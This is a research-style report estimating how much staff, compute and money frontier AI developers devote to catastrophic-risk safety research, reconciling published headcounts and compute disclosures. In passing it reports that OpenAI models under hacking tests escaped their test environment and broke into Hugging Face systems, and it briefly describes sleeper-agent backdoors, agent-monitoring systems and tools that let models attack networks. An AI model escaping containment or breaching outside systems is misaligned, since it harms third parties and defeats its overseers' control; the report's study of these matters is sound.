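# How much frontier AI developers spend on catastrophic-risk safety research: estimates of staff, compute and money

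## What would a figure for safety spending measure?

Spending on catastrophic-risk safety research is the staff time, computing power and money that AI companies put into preventing very large harms from their own technology. The companies that build the most capable models publish little about it, so outsiders estimate it from staff counts, financial accounts, research papers, job advertisements and the few figures companies have disclosed for the share of computing power that goes to safety. One careful estimate for a company can be several times another without either being wrong, because "safety" and "spending" each have more than one reasonable meaning.

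People want the figures mainly because safety research is partly a public good, which is something that benefits people who did not pay for it and is not used up by sharing. If one company works out how to stop a model from deceiving its operators and publishes the method, rivals can copy it for free, and people who have never heard of the company are safer. A company that pays the full cost of such work but gets only a fraction of the benefit has a reason to do too little of it. Economists call this underprovision, meaning that spending stops at a point where another dollar would still bring society more than a dollar of benefit.

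### The companies

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. According to *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress, the five with the most computing power in 2025 and 2026 were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI would in principle include the leading Chinese companies too, since they compete on capability with less hardware, but it began with the American ones because it knows that industry better.

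Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are parts of much larger companies, so "all staff" is an awkward total for them. Google's total, for example, would include people who sell advertising. Counting the hardware a company owns is awkward too, because Google rents much of its computing power to other firms or gives it to other parts of the business, where DeepMind cannot use it, while Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent theirs from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore tracks the computing power a developer uses, regardless of who owns it.

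### What the research consists of

Catastrophic-risk safety research is meant to prevent very large harms from AI, such as people losing control of AI systems or a model helping someone build a mass-casualty weapon. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* says that powerful systems could themselves cause a catastrophe by strategically pursuing dangerous goals or by making innocent mistakes where the stakes are high.

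Alignment research is work on making a model reliably do what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. It includes finding out how this can fail. For instance, Anthropic researchers showed that a model can behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, then follow hidden, harmful instructions. They called such models sleeper agents.

Interpretability research studies how a model produces its outputs. Developers don't write a language model's rules by hand. Training adjusts a huge collection of numbers until the outputs are good, and developers can't tell why the model works just by reading those numbers. The mission of Anthropic's interpretability team is to understand how such models work internally, "as a foundation for AI safety and positive outcomes".

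Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could do serious damage if it tried, or if a user tried with its help. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team (a red team plays the attacker) runs them for cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* describes one example, in which a company researcher worked with academics on Incalmo, a set of tools that lets current language models successfully attack realistic computer networks. Testers can use the tools to have each new model attempt similar attacks and notice when it needs less help.

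Oversight of AI agents is another borderline case. An agent is a model that carries out actions, such as running code, without a person approving each step. Anthropic runs a monitor that checks agents' actions beforehand and can block them. In August 2026 it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. A second system reviews the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. Designing such a monitor is clearly research, but running it daily looks more like operations, and an estimator has to decide whether to count that work.

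All of this stands apart from capabilities research, which is research meant to make models more able, faster or cheaper.

### What sits next to it

Several other activities at a frontier developer are also called safety work, or sound like it. Safeguards are the filters, monitoring and enforcement that protect deployed products from misuse. Anthropic, for example, has blocked its models from posting on social media and from interacting with government websites. Some safeguards guard against catastrophe, such as filters that block questions about making a pathogen, while others deal with spam and fraud. The same staff may handle both.

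Information security protects the models and the data behind them from intruders. One possible measure is to do sensitive work on isolated networks, though Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that early discussions had left it sceptical that this was feasible within one or two years. Policy work is directed at governments, and Anthropic's goals include a roadmap for policymakers. Ordinary product reliability includes keeping the service running at busy hours. Anthropic says its engineering team builds the systems that make Claude, its family of models, "reliable and trustworthy", a description that could apply equally to a safety team's work.

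The narrow definition leaves these activities out because companies have stronger commercial reasons to fund them. A company loses business quickly if it leaks customers' data or its product often goes down. It has much less to gain commercially from learning whether a model three generations ahead could deceive its overseers. Leaving these activities out doesn't imply that they are less valuable. Security, for example, may well prevent more harm per dollar than some alignment research, because a thief who copies a model can remove all its safeguards.

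Organisation charts are a poor guide to which staff work on catastrophic-risk safety research. A job advertisement, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)*, places that team within the company's Policy organization, so anyone who counted safety researchers by department and excluded "policy" would miss the people who test for dangerous capabilities. But counting the whole team would include some work that is not closely related to catastrophic risk, such as its published explanation of the origins of the curves in a decades-old cryptographic standard.

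### Work that serves both purposes

Work that serves both safety and capability or product quality is the hardest to classify. The standard example is using human feedback to train a model to follow instructions. People mark which of two answers from the model they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict those preferences, then adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher scores from the second.

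The preferences used in training may include both "does not explain how to make nerve gas" and "does what the user asked, in the format the user asked for". The training procedure is the same for both. Before this step, a language model tends to continue the user's text even when the user wanted an answer to a question, so the technique did a great deal to turn language models into products people would pay for. It also remains one of the main ways to get a model to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic's description of its alignment training covers both purposes, including methods for making Claude "helpful, harmless, and honest" and work on the ideal persona for an assistant.

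An estimator can count all of this as safety, none of it, or some fraction, and the choice usually depends on the figure's purpose. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want to limit how fast AI improves, so they class any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, regardless of how much it helps safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, lean the same way but acknowledge that the boundaries are fuzzy. A company reporting its own safety spending has an incentive to count such work as safety.

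### People, computing power and money

Once the work has a boundary, there are three things to count inside it.

Staff are the easiest input to count for an outsider, who can find many of them through papers, staff pages and professional profiles. The proper unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person's full working time or the same amount split among part-timers. But a headcount doesn't measure the resources each person has, and it is becoming a weaker measure of research effort as AI takes over more of the research. IT之家 reported Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If a safety team of ten directs a thousand agents, counting only the ten people leaves out most of the team's research effort. For related reasons, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues,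 2026) proposes tracking the capital share of research spending and how researchers divide their time.

The second candidate is computing power, or compute. Developers use R&D compute to run experiments and train models, and inference compute to run finished models. The two overlap a little, because developers also run finished models internally, as coding assistants or test subjects, and that use belongs with R&D. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, suggests reporting compute in three categories: AI R&D, safety R&D, and inference for outside users.

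Compute is an attractive measure because someone could check it. Chips sit in buildings and draw electricity, and Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). But safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model does, a caveat that IT之家 also attributes to Anthropic, and a team can do excellent work with a tiny share of the chips. A low compute share is therefore weaker evidence of neglect than it first looks, although it could also mean that a safety team wants more chips and cannot get them.

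A figure in money can combine staff and compute, but company accounts make it hard to produce. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* divides operating expenses, including pay in shares, into R&D compute, other compute, staffing and everything else. It gives the full split for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. For Anthropic, it could not separate out the cost of staff, let alone the cost of staff working on safety research.

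### Dividing by what?

A safety share is safety staff, compute or money divided by a stated total. For people, the total may be all staff or research staff. For compute, it may be R&D compute or all compute, and for money it is usually total costs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D compute over a single week, 13–20 July 2026. The estimate does not give safety work's share of Anthropic's total compute or its budget.

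A hypothetical company shows how much the choice matters. It has 4,000 employees, including 1,000 researchers. Forty people do alignment research, and another 60 work on safeguards.

| Who counts as safety staff | Share of 4,000 employees | Share of 1,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 40 alignment researchers | 1% | 4% |
| 40 alignment researchers and 60 safeguards staff | 2.5% | 10% |

The company could report 10% and a critic could report 1%, and both would have the arithmetic right. The 10% is correct only if the 1,000 researchers include the 60 safeguards staff. If the company lists them under operations instead, they must be added to the denominator, and the share becomes 100 out of 1,060, or about 9.4%. Accounting for part-time work can also lower the 1% figure. If ten of the 40 alignment researchers spend half their week improving the product, the company has 35 FTEs of alignment research,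 and the lowest share falls to just under 0.9%.

Compute and money give further answers for the same people. Say that each alignment researcher uses half as much R&D compute as the average researcher. The 40 are 4% of research staff, so they use 2% of R&D compute. If researchers all earn the same, and the research budget is one quarter pay and three quarters compute, the alignment team's share of that budget is

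0.25 × 4% + 0.75 × 2% = 2.5%.

The more a company spends on chips relative to salaries, the closer this figure gets to the compute share. If research makes up half of the company's total costs, 2.5% of research spending is 1.25% of total spending.

The same thing happens with compute alone. Dean and Larsen give a made-up disclosure in which 64% of a company's compute goes to capabilities R&D, 4% to other R&D and 4% to classifiers that watch for misuse, while the rest serves customers or stands idle. "Other R&D" is 4% of all compute but 5.9% of R&D compute, and adding the classifiers raises the share of all compute to 8%. "Other R&D" is also not a reliable measure of safety research, because the category covers any research with minimal effects on capabilities, including some product development.

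Every share also needs a date, because the totals grow quickly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If a safety team's compute budget doubled over that year, its share of the total would still fall by a third.

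## How many people at the frontier developers work on safety?

Two outsiders have published counts that cover several frontier developers, and one total is more than four times the other. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had a total of 85 full-time-equivalent safety staff in September 2025. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary on a news-digest site, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson counted about 373 people in March 2026 at the same three companies plus xAI (now SpaceXAI), which has a tiny safety team. Six months of hiring explains a little of the difference, but most of it seems to come from guesswork and from how broadly each person defined safety work.

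### McAleese's list of organisations

McAleese tried to measure the whole field of AI safety, including companies, and published the results on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers post. McAleese searched for organisations with Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that browses the web and writes up what it finds, and then visited their websites. For each organisation, McAleese looked at the team page, LinkedIn profiles, and the work it had produced and who was named on it. The final number was "an intuitive guess based on this information".

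The list of technical organisations includes 67 that were active in 2025, with 604 FTEs in total. The first version gave 620 because it included one organisation twice. Four of the organisations are frontier developers: Anthropic with 40 FTEs, Google DeepMind with 30, OpenAI with 15 and Meta with 5. Together they have 90 FTEs, or 15% of the total. The British government's AI Security Institute has 50, more than any of the four companies.

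McAleese counted a team only if it worked full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and gave Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team as an example. A second list covers people who work on policy and governance, with about 500 FTEs at 49 organisations. It includes 10 each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but has no entry for Anthropic, although Anthropic employs policy staff. When a commenter questioned which companies were on the second list, McAleese promised to add more of the frontier developers.

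Several readers thought the company figures looked too low. One was surprised that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had so few technical safety researchers, and asked how McAleese had estimated the numbers. McAleese replied that one approach was to read a company's research agenda and publications, such as Google DeepMind's safety agenda, and estimate how many people the work involved. McAleese also accepted that the figures could be too low because both companies had been growing quickly. Another commenter believed that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with the 30 listed.

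McAleese acknowledged a more serious weakness, which is that a company might have many people who work on safety only some of the time. If 300 researchers at a company each spent a tenth of their time on safety, they would supply 30 FTEs, as many as McAleese estimated for all of Google DeepMind, but none of them would appear on a safety team's web page. An FTE figure is supposed to include these fractions of people's time, but McAleese's company figures are estimates of how many people do safety research full-time. The true number of FTEs must be higher, by an amount that nobody outside the companies can see.

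A commenter also objected that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations rather than people who work on AI safety. The commenter, who works in academia, knew of plenty of safety research by people who don't use that label. McAleese agreed that the total was a proxy. The list does include the frontier developers, though team pages can miss safety researchers inside a company too.

Another reader tried to estimate the size of the undercount. In 2022 McAleese thought there had been fewer than 50 technical safety researchers in the world in 2016, but the 2025 post put the 2016 number at more than 100. The reader argued that if McAleese keeps finding people missed in earlier counts, the current total is probably also too low, and that the past revisions suggest adding 50–100%.

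Part of the upward revision comes from a change in the model, which weakens that argument. The 2022 model assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily to its present size. The 2025 model assumes that each organisation has always been as big as it is now, so it gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. McAleese admitted that this is probably too high. The change raises every past figure without adding any newly identified researchers. McAleese also said that the new list covers more organisations, which is the kind of revision the argument relies on, but the frontier developers were unlikely to be among those he had overlooked. The argument can therefore justify roughly doubling the company figures, but not much more.

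The same assumption makes the post's growth rate unsuitable here. McAleese found that technical FTEs grew by 21% a year, but he assumed that each organisation stays the same size, so the total rises only when a new one is founded, and hiring at Anthropic or OpenAI has no effect on it. A commenter compared the 21% with growth of 30–40% a year among capabilities researchers. Safety may well be falling behind, as that comparison implies, but a growth rate that leaves out hiring at existing organisations can't establish it.

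### Olson's count

Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Olson called the staffing figures "a rough estimate" and described investment in safety roles as negligible compared with the money going into more powerful systems.

Mentat's summary lists about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. According to the summary, the counting method is undisclosed and there is no definition of a safety role. A count could reasonably include only alignment research, or also red-teaming, policy, and "trust and safety" (dealing with abuse by users).

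Mentat gives a partial breakdown by company, with reported figures of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. It is unclear whether these numbers are Olson's own or come from other press reports. If they are Olson's, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together have about 170 safety staff, but the split between them is unknown.

The denominator is easier to reconstruct. Evans (2026), in a newsletter of 22 March, cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had 4,500 staff. The blog post *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026) quotes that number from an Olson column of 5 February. If Olson used the same figures in March, the two companies account for 6,500 of the March total, leaving at least 4,500 for Google DeepMind and xAI. Olson's February column also put Google's workforce at 183,000, so the March total must include only the DeepMind part of Google. Including all of Google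 would have made the share about 0.2%.

Sources also disagree about total staff, but this affects the safety share less than errors in the count of safety staff. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a post on a blog critical of the industry, put Anthropic's staff at about 1,500 in March, a quarter below Olson's February figure. Taking 500 people off the total raises the safety share only from 3.4% to 3.6%, whereas an error of 500 in the count of safety staff would be larger than the count itself.

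The pooled share of 3.4% is also a poor guide to any particular company, because the companies differ so much. If OpenAI has 200 safety staff out of 4,500, its share is 4.4%, while a team of two or three at xAI would be well under 1% of any plausible workforce.

### Why one count is four times the other

Without xAI's two or three people, Olson's total is about 370, compared with McAleese's 85 for the same three companies. Adjustments supported by at least some evidence can explain part of the difference.

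Olson may well have counted governance staff like the 20 at OpenAI and Google DeepMind on McAleese's second list. Adding those 20 brings the total to 105.

Another adjustment is for growth between September 2025 and March 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reported, from the company's registration filing, that Anthropic had roughly 940 staff at the end of 2024. It had 2,000 by early February 2026, so it grew by about 40% every six months. If the safety teams at all three companies grew at that pace, they were about 40% larger by March 2026. McAleese's annual rate of 21% gives a low figure of about 10% for the half-year, though for the reasons above that rate doesn't really measure hiring.

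The last adjustment is for people McAleese missed. The low figure adds a third, the gap between 30 and 40 at Google DeepMind. The high figure doubles the count, based on the most pessimistic reading of McAleese's past revisions.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at the three companies, September 2025 | 85 | 85 |
| Add governance staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 105 | 105 |
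| Add six months of growth (10% or 40%) | 116 | 147 |
| Correct for missed staff (add a third, or double) | 154 | 294 |
| Olson's count without xAI, March 2026 | 370 | 370 |

Even with every adjustment at its high setting, about 75 people remain unaccounted for, and at the low settings more than 200 do. These people presumably do work that Olson counted and McAleese did not, such as running safeguards, unless one of the two guessed badly.

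Most of the unexplained difference seems to be at OpenAI, assuming that Olson's total includes the reported 200. For Anthropic and Google DeepMind together, the same steps raise McAleese's count from 80 (70 technical staff and 10 in governance) to between 117 and 224. Olson's implied 170 is within that range, so the two counts may be consistent for those companies. For OpenAI, the steps raise McAleese's count from 25 to between 37 and 70, which is still well below 200.

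The best evidence for reconciling the estimates of 15 and 200 for OpenAI comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who left the company earlier in 2024. He told Fortune (2024) that August that OpenAI once had about 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and that departures had cut this to about 16. McAleese's estimate of 15 a year later is almost the same, though it may have been influenced by Kokotajlo's figure, which was already public. The two figures still suggest that 15 was a fair estimate for a narrow group of people studying the most extreme risks, at least before any hiring in 2025, and that the 200 includes several other kinds of staff.

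One recent departure shows who those other staff might be. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reported that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had resigned. A count of the team's members would have included him, but a count of people who write technical safety papers quite possibly would not.

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister in early 2026 after a disagreement over an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. Intelligibberish called Beiermeister one of OpenAI's top safety executives, while the newsletter Memorandum, relaying the Wall Street Journal's report, described the person dismissed as a vice president of product policy. Whether to allow sexual content in a chatbot is a safety question for some users, but it is unrelated to catastrophic risk. Beiermeister's job falls outside the definition of catastrophic-risk safety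 research used here, as would many other jobs that a journalist might call safety work.

Dividing McAleese's 85 safety staff by Olson's 11,000 employees gives 0.8%, compared with Olson's 3.4%. Both percentages use the same denominator, so the whole difference comes from who counts as safety staff and how well each person counted them. The 0.8% shouldn't be used as an estimate in its own right, because the 85 dates from September 2025 and the 11,000 from March 2026, when the companies were larger. The 11,000 also includes everyone at xAI, for which McAleese has no entry.

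The frontier developers' share of safety researchers also depends on which count is used. On McAleese's figures, they have 90 of 604 technical FTEs (15%), and the rest work at universities, non-profits, start-ups and government institutes. If the four companies in Olson's count had 373 and Meta had 5, while everyone else stayed at McAleese's 514, the developers' share would be 42%. That overstates the change, since a looser definition would also add people outside the companies. The published counts are not enough to determine which share is closer, which matters to anyone deciding whether to fund outside groups or press companies to hire more.

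### Total staff since March 2026

Olson's 3.4% figure was out of date within months because the companies grew so fast. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' account of its filing, up from 2,000 in early February. OpenAI planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. If it does, and headcount stays the same at Google DeepMind and xAI, the four companies will have about 17,800 staff. Olson's 373 safety staff would be 2.1% of that total. To keep the share at 3.4%, the companies would need roughly 600 safety staff, about 230 more than in March.

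It is hard to say whether they have hired that many. Evans described OpenAI's planned growth as covering every function, which would include safety. Intelligibberish listed the focus as product development, engineering, research and sales, and considered it a bad sign that safety was not on the list. Both descriptions are consistent with a safety team that doubled or one that stayed the same size, because many safety researchers have "research" or "engineering" in their job titles. EconoTimes reported a staff number for Anthropic as a whole, without a breakdown for safety.

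McAleese estimated in September 2025 that Anthropic had 40 technical safety staff. The company's workforce at the time was presumably between the 940 employees it had at the end of 2024 and the 2,000 it had in early February 2026. Forty people would be 4.3% of the first figure and 2% of the second, so the fairest estimate of the share is 2–4%. Dividing the same 40 by the 5,300 employees of September 2026 gives less than 0.8%, but this assumes that Anthropic added thousands of people without hiring any more safety researchers, which nobody has claimed.

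### Departures and reorganisations

Much of what outsiders know about safety staffing comes from news about people leaving. The best known example is Kokotajlo's account from 2024, the year OpenAI closed its Superalignment team. Kokotajlo told Fortune that people focused on AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized". The count is one critic's recollection after leaving the company, though Kokotajlo knew many of the people involved. Kokotajlo could see colleagues going but reported having no view of what went on among OpenAI's leaders, so the numbers deserve more trust than the explanation for them. They describe August 2024, when OpenAI was much smaller than it is now.

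Departures are a poor way to track the number of safety staff, because reporters cover well-known researchers who resign with a warning but rarely cover their replacements. Intelligibberish reported that Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 and wrote in his letter of "constant pressures to set aside what matters most". The letter is useful testimony about the company, but his departure reduced the headcount by only one, and perhaps only for a few weeks. Anthropic as a whole was growing by hundreds of people at the time.

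The lists of departures also mix different kinds of people, so their totals don't measure the loss of safety staff. Memorandum grouped Sharma's resignation with several others from the same period. These included the resignations of Zoe Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher who objected to the company's advertising plans, and of some of xAI's co-founders, who may have done no safety work.

Reorganisations are worse, because they can change a count when nobody has joined or left. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its 16-month-old Mission Alignment team, whose seven members worked to help ensure that the company's work benefited humanity. According to Intelligibberish, OpenAI moved the seven to other parts of the company, and the team's leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist", studying how the world will change in response to AI. Intelligibberish's *The Guard Dog and the Fortune Teller* treats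 the episode as part of a pattern of forming safety teams and then dissolving them, though it notes that OpenAI called the change a "routine reorganization".

A count of safety staff by team would fall by seven that week. That is a small share of the 200 safety staff that press reports attribute to OpenAI, but nearly half of McAleese's estimate of 15. McAleese may never have included the team, though, since its work was only partly technical.

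All seven may have continued the same projects under new managers, in which case the amount of safety work didn't change and the lower count is wrong. If they all moved to product teams instead, the work stopped, but an outsider relying on old LinkedIn profiles would report no change. Achiam's new job title doesn't show whether he still works on safety, because research on how AI will affect the world might help prevent a catastrophe or might have more to do with forecasting and public relations.

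The same ambiguity applies to the team's creation, around October 2024. If OpenAI staffed it with existing employees, the number of people on safety teams rose by up to seven without any hiring. Safety headcount would appear to rise in late 2024 and fall in early 2026, but reorganisation alone could explain both changes. To find out whether the seven people's work changed, someone would have to ask them what they worked on before, during and after their time on the team.

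The word "disbanded" can mislead, and so can the companies' reassurances. A company that spreads its safety staff among product teams can truthfully say that nobody has lost a job, and can add that safety is now everyone's responsibility. But people who report to a product manager may have to put the product's deadlines first, and their safety work can shrink from five days a week to one without any announcement. A count of full-time safety staff would drop suddenly when the team closed, and would not reflect the safety work that continued or its later decline.

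### The counts side by side

The table leaves out the adjusted totals above, which depend on assumed growth and error rates. "Technical" means full-time work on technical safety or interpretability, as McAleese defines it.

| Estimate | Date | Numerator | Denominator | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese, three companies: 14% of the field | September 2025 | 85 technical FTEs: Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 | 604 technical FTEs worldwide | Websites, LinkedIn, research output, then an intuitive guess |
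| McAleese, the same three and Meta: 15% of the field | September 2025 | 90 technical FTEs | 604 technical FTEs worldwide | As above |
| McAleese, governance staff: 4% of the non-technical field | September 2025 | 20 FTEs: OpenAI 10, Google DeepMind 10 | About 500 non-technical FTEs worldwide | As above |
| Commenter on McAleese's post | After the September 2025 post | More than 40 people on Google DeepMind's safety team | None | Commenter's own belief |
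| Olson, as relayed by Mentat: 3.4% | March 2026 | About 373 people working full-time on safety | More than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI | Undisclosed |
| Press reports relayed by Mentat: 4.4% of OpenAI | Around March 2026 | About 200 safety staff | About 4,500 OpenAI staff | Unknown; possibly part of Olson's count |
| Kokotajlo, in Fortune: about half remaining | August 2024 | About 16 AGI safety staff at OpenAI | About 30 before the departures | Former employee's recollection |
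| McAleese's numerator over Olson's denominator: 0.8% | September 2025 and March 2026 | 85 technical FTEs | More than 11,000 staff | Illustration only; the dates and companies don't match |

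## What share of research compute goes to safety?

Outsiders have to guess how many people at a frontier developer work on safety, but one company has published a figure for compute. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of the compute it used for AI R&D from 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety work. It released the estimate on 17 September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with figures on how much of its research AI performs and how well people oversee its AI agents.

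Wheatley reported that Anthropic's figure came days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Anyone enforcing a slowdown would want to know how much compute goes into making models more capable. A measure designed for that purpose will tend to count doubtful cases as capabilities work, as Anthropic's does.

### How Anthropic got to 6%

Anthropic calculated safety's share of its compute for AI R&D, which excludes the chips that serve Claude to customers. According to IT之家, work that improves both safety and capabilities doesn't count as safety. Anthropic also left out the compute that runs its misuse classifiers.

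Under these rules, looking inside a finished model for signs of deception would presumably count as safety, but training on human feedback would not, because it serves both purposes.

Dean and Larsen, whose proposal for slowing AI uses nearly the same rule, describe how a company could sort its computing jobs this way. It would log the chip type and hours used for every job, then convert the hours into a common unit, because newer chips do more work per hour. AI and human reviewers would label each job as capabilities work or not, and the company would estimate idle time separately.

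Converting chip-hours into the amount of computing done is easy to overlook. If safety researchers use 10% of chip-hours, all on chips half as fast as everyone else's, they do only 5.3% of the computing.

Anthropic calls its estimate conservative, and both of its choices do lower the safety share. If another 10% of R&D compute went to mixed-purpose work that helped both safety and capabilities, counting half of it as safety would raise the share to 11%, and counting all of it would raise the share to 16%. The true amount of mixed-purpose work may well be higher, because developers apply methods such as training on human feedback to their largest models.

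In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical disclosure, classifiers use about 5.9 units of compute for every 100 units of R&D compute. At that ratio, adding classifiers to both the safety total and the denominator would raise Anthropic's safety share from 6% to 11.2%. But running classifiers is a safeguard rather than research, so Anthropic was right to leave them out if the aim is to measure catastrophic-risk safety research.

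The share for catastrophic-risk research alone could be below 6%, despite the conservative rules. "Safety work" can include research on lesser harms, such as chatbots that make users emotionally dependent on them, and neither IT之家 nor EconoTimes describes the 6% as limited to catastrophic risks.

### A disputed 12%

Anthropic also gave a figure of about 12%, but press reports disagree about what it measures. IT之家 reported that safety received about 12% of the compute used in AI-driven R&D, meaning research that AI agents largely carry out themselves. EconoTimes reported instead that AI-driven R&D used about 12% of all the company's AI R&D compute.

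If IT之家 is right, safety's share of AI-driven R&D compute is twice its share of all R&D compute. If a quarter of R&D compute were AI-driven, half of all safety compute would be in that quarter, and safety would get only 4% of the rest. That is plausible if safety researchers use agents heavily to write tests and read transcripts but seldom need large training runs. If EconoTimes is right, the 12% is not a safety share.

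Other details in the disclosure give EconoTimes some support. According to the disclosure, Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and a company considering such a limit would naturally measure that share. The number would also be compatible with Anthropic's separate estimate that Claude led about 26% of the company's R&D in August, since AI could lead a quarter of the work while using an eighth of the compute if people still direct the biggest training runs. For that estimate, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July records and had Claude judge how far AI had automated each kind of task.

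IT之家's account could still be right. It appeared within hours of the disclosure and gives both percentages as safety shares. But the 12% is much less certain than the 6%, which the two reports agree on.

### One week in July

Anthropic calls its numbers a snapshot. They cover one week, so they can't show a trend. That week may not have been typical, because a large training run can occupy many of a company's chips for weeks and then end.

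Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) on its newest models for two weeks that summer. It also put its largest planned run on hold while it ran smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards. Safety's share of research compute would probably have been higher during the pause than a month earlier, even if the safety researchers' work had not changed.

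A longer series of figures could be misleading too, because the share depends on how fast other compute use grows. If a company started at Anthropic's 6%, then doubled its safety compute every year while the rest of its R&D compute tripled, the safety share would fall to about 4% after one year and keep falling.

| Year | Safety compute | Other R&D compute | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 94 | 6.0% |
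| 1 | 12 | 282 | 4.1% |
| 2 | 24 | 846 | 2.8% |
| 3 | 48 | 2,538 | 1.9% |

After three years the safety researchers have eight times as much compute, but their share has fallen by more than two thirds.

The growth rates in the table are invented, though there are reasons to expect capabilities compute to grow quickly. Epoch AI found that growth in revenue and funding had let Anthropic and OpenAI expand their compute faster than the world as a whole, and expected this to continue in 2026. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, adds that AI itself gives a developer a reason to use more R&D compute. Tadepalli's argument uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

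(research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

Labour here includes work done by AI. Researchers come up with ideas, write code and use compute to run tests, so more labour makes each extra chip more useful. In this model, doubling labour raises the value of an extra unit of compute by about 46%. If the price of chips and the value of progress stay the same, the company then profits from adding compute until its compute has doubled too.

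The same logic should apply to safety researchers, who also have ideas to test. If AI speeds them up as much as capabilities researchers, something else must explain a falling safety share. Safety work may need less compute, or the company may be giving new chips to capabilities teams first. The second would be a much stronger reason to worry, but the share would fall in either case.

Anthropic's caveat that safety research needs less compute than training makes sense, because much of the work is on existing models. Testing whether a finished model can attack a computer network requires running it many times, but training is far more expensive, and the company has already paid for it.

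Making safety work more efficient also lowers its share of compute. If engineers halved the compute needed to run the classifiers, the safety share in the example that includes them would fall from 11.2% to 8.7%, although the classifiers would check just as much traffic. A research team that learned to run its experiments on a smaller model would also reduce its share.

Safety's share of research compute can also rise much faster than the amount of compute it gets. In Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown, a company cuts capabilities R&D from 64% to 19% of its total compute and raises other R&D from 4% to 11%. Compute for other R&D less than triples, but its share of R&D compute increases more than sixfold, from 5.9% to about 37%. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if developers coordinate on pacing, and anyone comparing the new numbers with July's would need to know how much of the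 shift came from capabilities research shrinking.

### Other developers

Anthropic's 6% is the only known figure of its kind as of early December 2026. No equivalent figure is known for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI or the leading Chinese developers. Epoch AI's spending breakdowns for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai have no separate line for safety.

OpenAI has come closest to disclosing this share, with a figure for the cost of monitoring. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026, set out stronger safeguards for the company's own research. A month earlier, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking skills had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code.

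The Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported that, by OpenAI's estimate, monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, though the figure varies widely between tasks (刘, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tool use by models at or above the level of its Sol model. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity.

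That 20% is measured against only the inference that OpenAI monitors, and the company's total R&D compute could be many times larger. If the monitored inference made up 30% of R&D compute before monitoring began, the monitors would add 6 units of compute to every 100, for a share of 5.7%. If it made up 10%, the share would be about 2%. Most of this compute runs monitors rather than research, so even as a share of R&D compute, the figure would not be comparable with Anthropic's. The monitoring figure is also unrelated to the 20% of compute that OpenAI promised to alignment research in 2023.

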